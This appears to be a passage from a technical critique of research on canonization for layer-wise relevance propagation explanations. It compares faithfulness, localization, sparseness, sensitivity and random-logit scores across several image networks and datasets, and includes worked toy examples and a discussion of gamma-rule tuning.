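For each measure, the supplement allows 21 comparisons on ImageNet, from seven networks and three methods. Counting changes in the printed two-decimal scores gives:

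| Measure | Improved | Unchanged | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AoPC | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Sparseness | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Average sensitivity | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Random-logit score | 7 | 3 | 11 |

The case for canonization therefore looks much stronger on localization than on most other measures. These counts don't reflect the size of each change. The networks are also not independent tests, since two DenseNets are likely to behave alike.

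The two faithfulness measures agree on DenseNets, where the correlation rose in five of the six comparisons. But it fell in five of the six comparisons that used an LRP composite on VGG-16 and the two ResNets. For ResNet-50 under alpha-2-beta-1, the correlation fell from 0.04 to 0.01 while AoPC stayed at 0.37.

This conflict is not strong evidence against canonization because the correlations are so small. None exceeds 0.09 on ImageNet, so the sum of relevance over a random set of pixels hardly predicts the change in output, with or without canonization. On EfficientNets the correlation was almost always zero because, as Pahde and colleagues found, the perturbations did not change the model's output. They used larger perturbations on Pascal VOC, but most correlations there were still between 0 and 0.05.

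AoPC depends only on the order of the regions, while the correlation also depends on the amounts of relevance and includes pixels of low relevance that hardly affect AoPC.

### Better localization without better faithfulness

On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, canonization left the AoPC of the two LRP composites unchanged but raised their relevance mass accuracy by 0.04 to 0.06 and their sparseness by 0.07 to 0.10. Their rank accuracy changed only slightly, by −0.01 to 0.02.

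This pattern would appear if canonization concentrated the relevance on pixels that already ranked high. Squaring the relevances in the four-pixel example has that effect:

| Heatmap | Order of pixels | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 3, 1) | Same | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| (25, 1, 9, 1) | Same | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The second heatmap is sparser and has more of its relevance on the object, but both would get the same score on any test that removes pixels in ranked order. The ResNet rankings may have changed even though the AoPC scores are identical, since different rankings can have equal averages. Still, the improvement in mass accuracy is not evidence that the heatmaps became more faithful.

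Sparseness can be misleading because a heatmap can concentrate relevance outside the object. For DenseNet-161 under Excitation Backprop, the heatmaps before canonization had a sparseness of 0.86, the highest on ImageNet for any network and method. They also had the lowest AoPC, 0.05, and only a quarter of their relevance was on the object. Canonization lowered the sparseness to 0.61, raised the AoPC to 0.30 and put 71% of the relevance on the object.

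Faithfulness and localization can also move in opposite directions. For EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, canonization raised the AoPC of Excitation Backprop from 0.24 to 0.27 but lowered its mass accuracy from 0.79 to 0.72. On Pascal VOC, both measures rose for the same network and method, with mass accuracy rising from 0.26 to 0.37. Centred objects may partly explain the high mass accuracy on ImageNet before canonization.

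Localization scores are also based on the assumption that the network uses the object. A ResNet-50 in *Faster ISNet* relied on a number in the background, so a faithful heatmap for it would have scored badly. A higher localization score therefore indicates a better explanation only if there is separate evidence that the network uses the object.

On MS COCO, canonization made DenseNet-121's heatmaps less sparse under two of the three methods and worsened EfficientNet-B0's localization under alpha-2-beta-1. Pahde and colleagues therefore slightly overstate its benefits when they write that it helped on every measure except faithfulness and the random-logit test.

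### Sensitivity to small changes in the image

Canonization made DenseNet heatmaps much more stable. For DenseNet-121 on ImageNet with epsilon-plus, average sensitivity fell from 0.63 to 0.19. It fell by similar amounts in the other five DenseNet comparisons.

Canonization worsened sensitivity in nine of ten ImageNet comparisons for the LRP composites on the other five networks. The largest increase was from 0.14 to 0.23, on EfficientNet-B4 with epsilon-plus. On Pascal VOC, most of the corresponding scores did not change, and none changed by more than 0.03.

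Low sensitivity is desirable only if the heatmap is also informative. A heatmap that highlighted the same central disc in every image would have a sensitivity of zero. In the EfficientNet-B4 example, AoPC rose from 0.13 to 0.24 and sparseness from 0.56 to 0.77 as sensitivity got worse. The earlier heatmap was more diffuse, and a diffuse heatmap can change little partly because it contains little detail to change.

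The DenseNet gain is easier to trust because AoPC also improved. Heatmaps that change a lot when the image changes slightly, and that rank its regions badly, probably contain much noise from the backward pass.

### The random-logit test

The random-logit test checks whether a heatmap depends on the class being explained. Excitation Backprop scored 1.00 on VGG-16 before and after canonization, so its heatmaps for two different classes were practically the same.

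When every layer uses the positive-only rule, the relevance for different classes tends to become nearly the same. Suppose each layer has two neurons. One passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and the other does the reverse. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after two layers (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). Each layer shrinks the difference to a fifth, so after ten layers almost none is left. With signed shares of 160% and −60%, each layer would multiply the difference by 2.2.

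In VGG-16, Excitation Backprop and epsilon-plus differ only in the fully connected layers, where epsilon-plus uses the epsilon rule instead of the positive-only rule. This change lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.57. Canonization then changes it to 0.54, so the choice of rule matters more than canonization here.

Canonization worsened the score in all six ImageNet comparisons on DenseNets. For DenseNet-161 under epsilon-plus, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.47, even though AoPC, localization and sensitivity all improved. But on MS COCO, all three DenseNet-121 scores improved, and the one under epsilon-plus fell from 0.61 to 0.48.

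A worse score does not necessarily mean a worse explanation. Heatmaps of random noise, generated separately for each class, would have a similarity near zero and therefore an excellent score. If the artifacts in an uncanonized DenseNet's heatmaps differ between classes, removing them can make the heatmaps more similar and so worsen the score. The high sensitivity of the uncanonized heatmaps makes this plausible, but these experiments do not test it directly.

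Explanations for different classes can also be legitimately similar. The 50 ImageNet classes include both collies and Shetland sheepdogs, and a network might use many of the same pixels as evidence for either breed. A score near 1.00 for nearly every pair of classes is a bad sign, but the ideal score isn't necessarily zero.

### Questions about images

Pahde and colleagues also tested the Relation Network on CLEVR-XAI, a set of 10,000 artificial images of simple objects with questions about them. About 40,000 simple questions ask about a property of one object, and 100,000 complex ones require reasoning about relationships between objects. The network chooses among 28 answers. Each question comes with masks that mark the relevant objects, which provide a clearer standard for localization than photographs do.

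Besides Excitation Backprop, they used a custom composite with the positive-only rule everywhere except the first convolution, which had a rule for bounded inputs. The scores below take the largest absolute relevance among a pixel's colour channels as the relevance of that pixel:

| Questions and method | Faithfulness | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Excitation Backprop | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.38 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.92 → 0.79 |
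| Simple, custom composite | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.46 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.82 |
| Complex, Excitation Backprop | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.81 |
| Complex, custom composite | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.70 → 0.82 |

Canonization changed mass accuracy by up to 0.18 but hardly changed faithfulness. It improved localization for the custom composite and worsened it for Excitation Backprop. These two methods differ only in the rule they apply to the first convolution, so that rule determined whether canonization seemed to help.

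The random-logit scores were between 0.98 and 1.00 with or without canonization. Both methods use the positive-only rule in the fully connected layers, so their heatmaps show which objects mattered but give almost no information about why the network chose one answer over another.

### Tuning the gamma rule on VGG-13

The comparisons so far used fixed rules, but Pahde and colleagues also ran a grid search over $\gamma$ on VGG-13, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-16. The gamma rule allows a different value in each layer, so they tried 1,296 combinations, each with and without canonization. Canonization shifted the best $\gamma$ for the early layers.

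Negative scales are one likely reason. With the bias left out, as in the paper's formula, they have no effect at $\gamma = 0$ but change the result at larger values. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, and its channel has a scale of −1 and a shift large enough to keep the neuron on. After merging, the inputs contribute −3 and 1. One unit of relevance divides as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Pass-through | Merged, bias left out |
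|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 1 | (1.2, −0.2) | (3, −2) |
| 3 | (1.09, −0.09) | (−3, 4) |
| 10 | (1.03, −0.03) | (−0.38, 1.38) |
| No limit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

At $\gamma = 2$ the merged denominator is $-3 + 3 = 0$, so the rule divides by zero. Near $\gamma = 2$ the shares become very large, and their signs flip as $\gamma$ passes 2. A value of $\gamma$ that works well before merging can therefore be a poor choice afterwards. Counting the bias prevents this problem in this example, because with a shift of 5 the contributions sum to 3 at $\gamma = 0$ and the denominator only grows as $\gamma$ rises.

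A $\gamma$ tuned on an uncanonized network therefore needs to be tuned again after canonization. If a test of canonization uses the same $\gamma$ for both layouts, the result partly depends on which layout that value suits better. A fairer test would tune the rules separately for each layout and compare the best settings on new images, because the best of 1,296 settings will usually score better on the images used to select it than on others.
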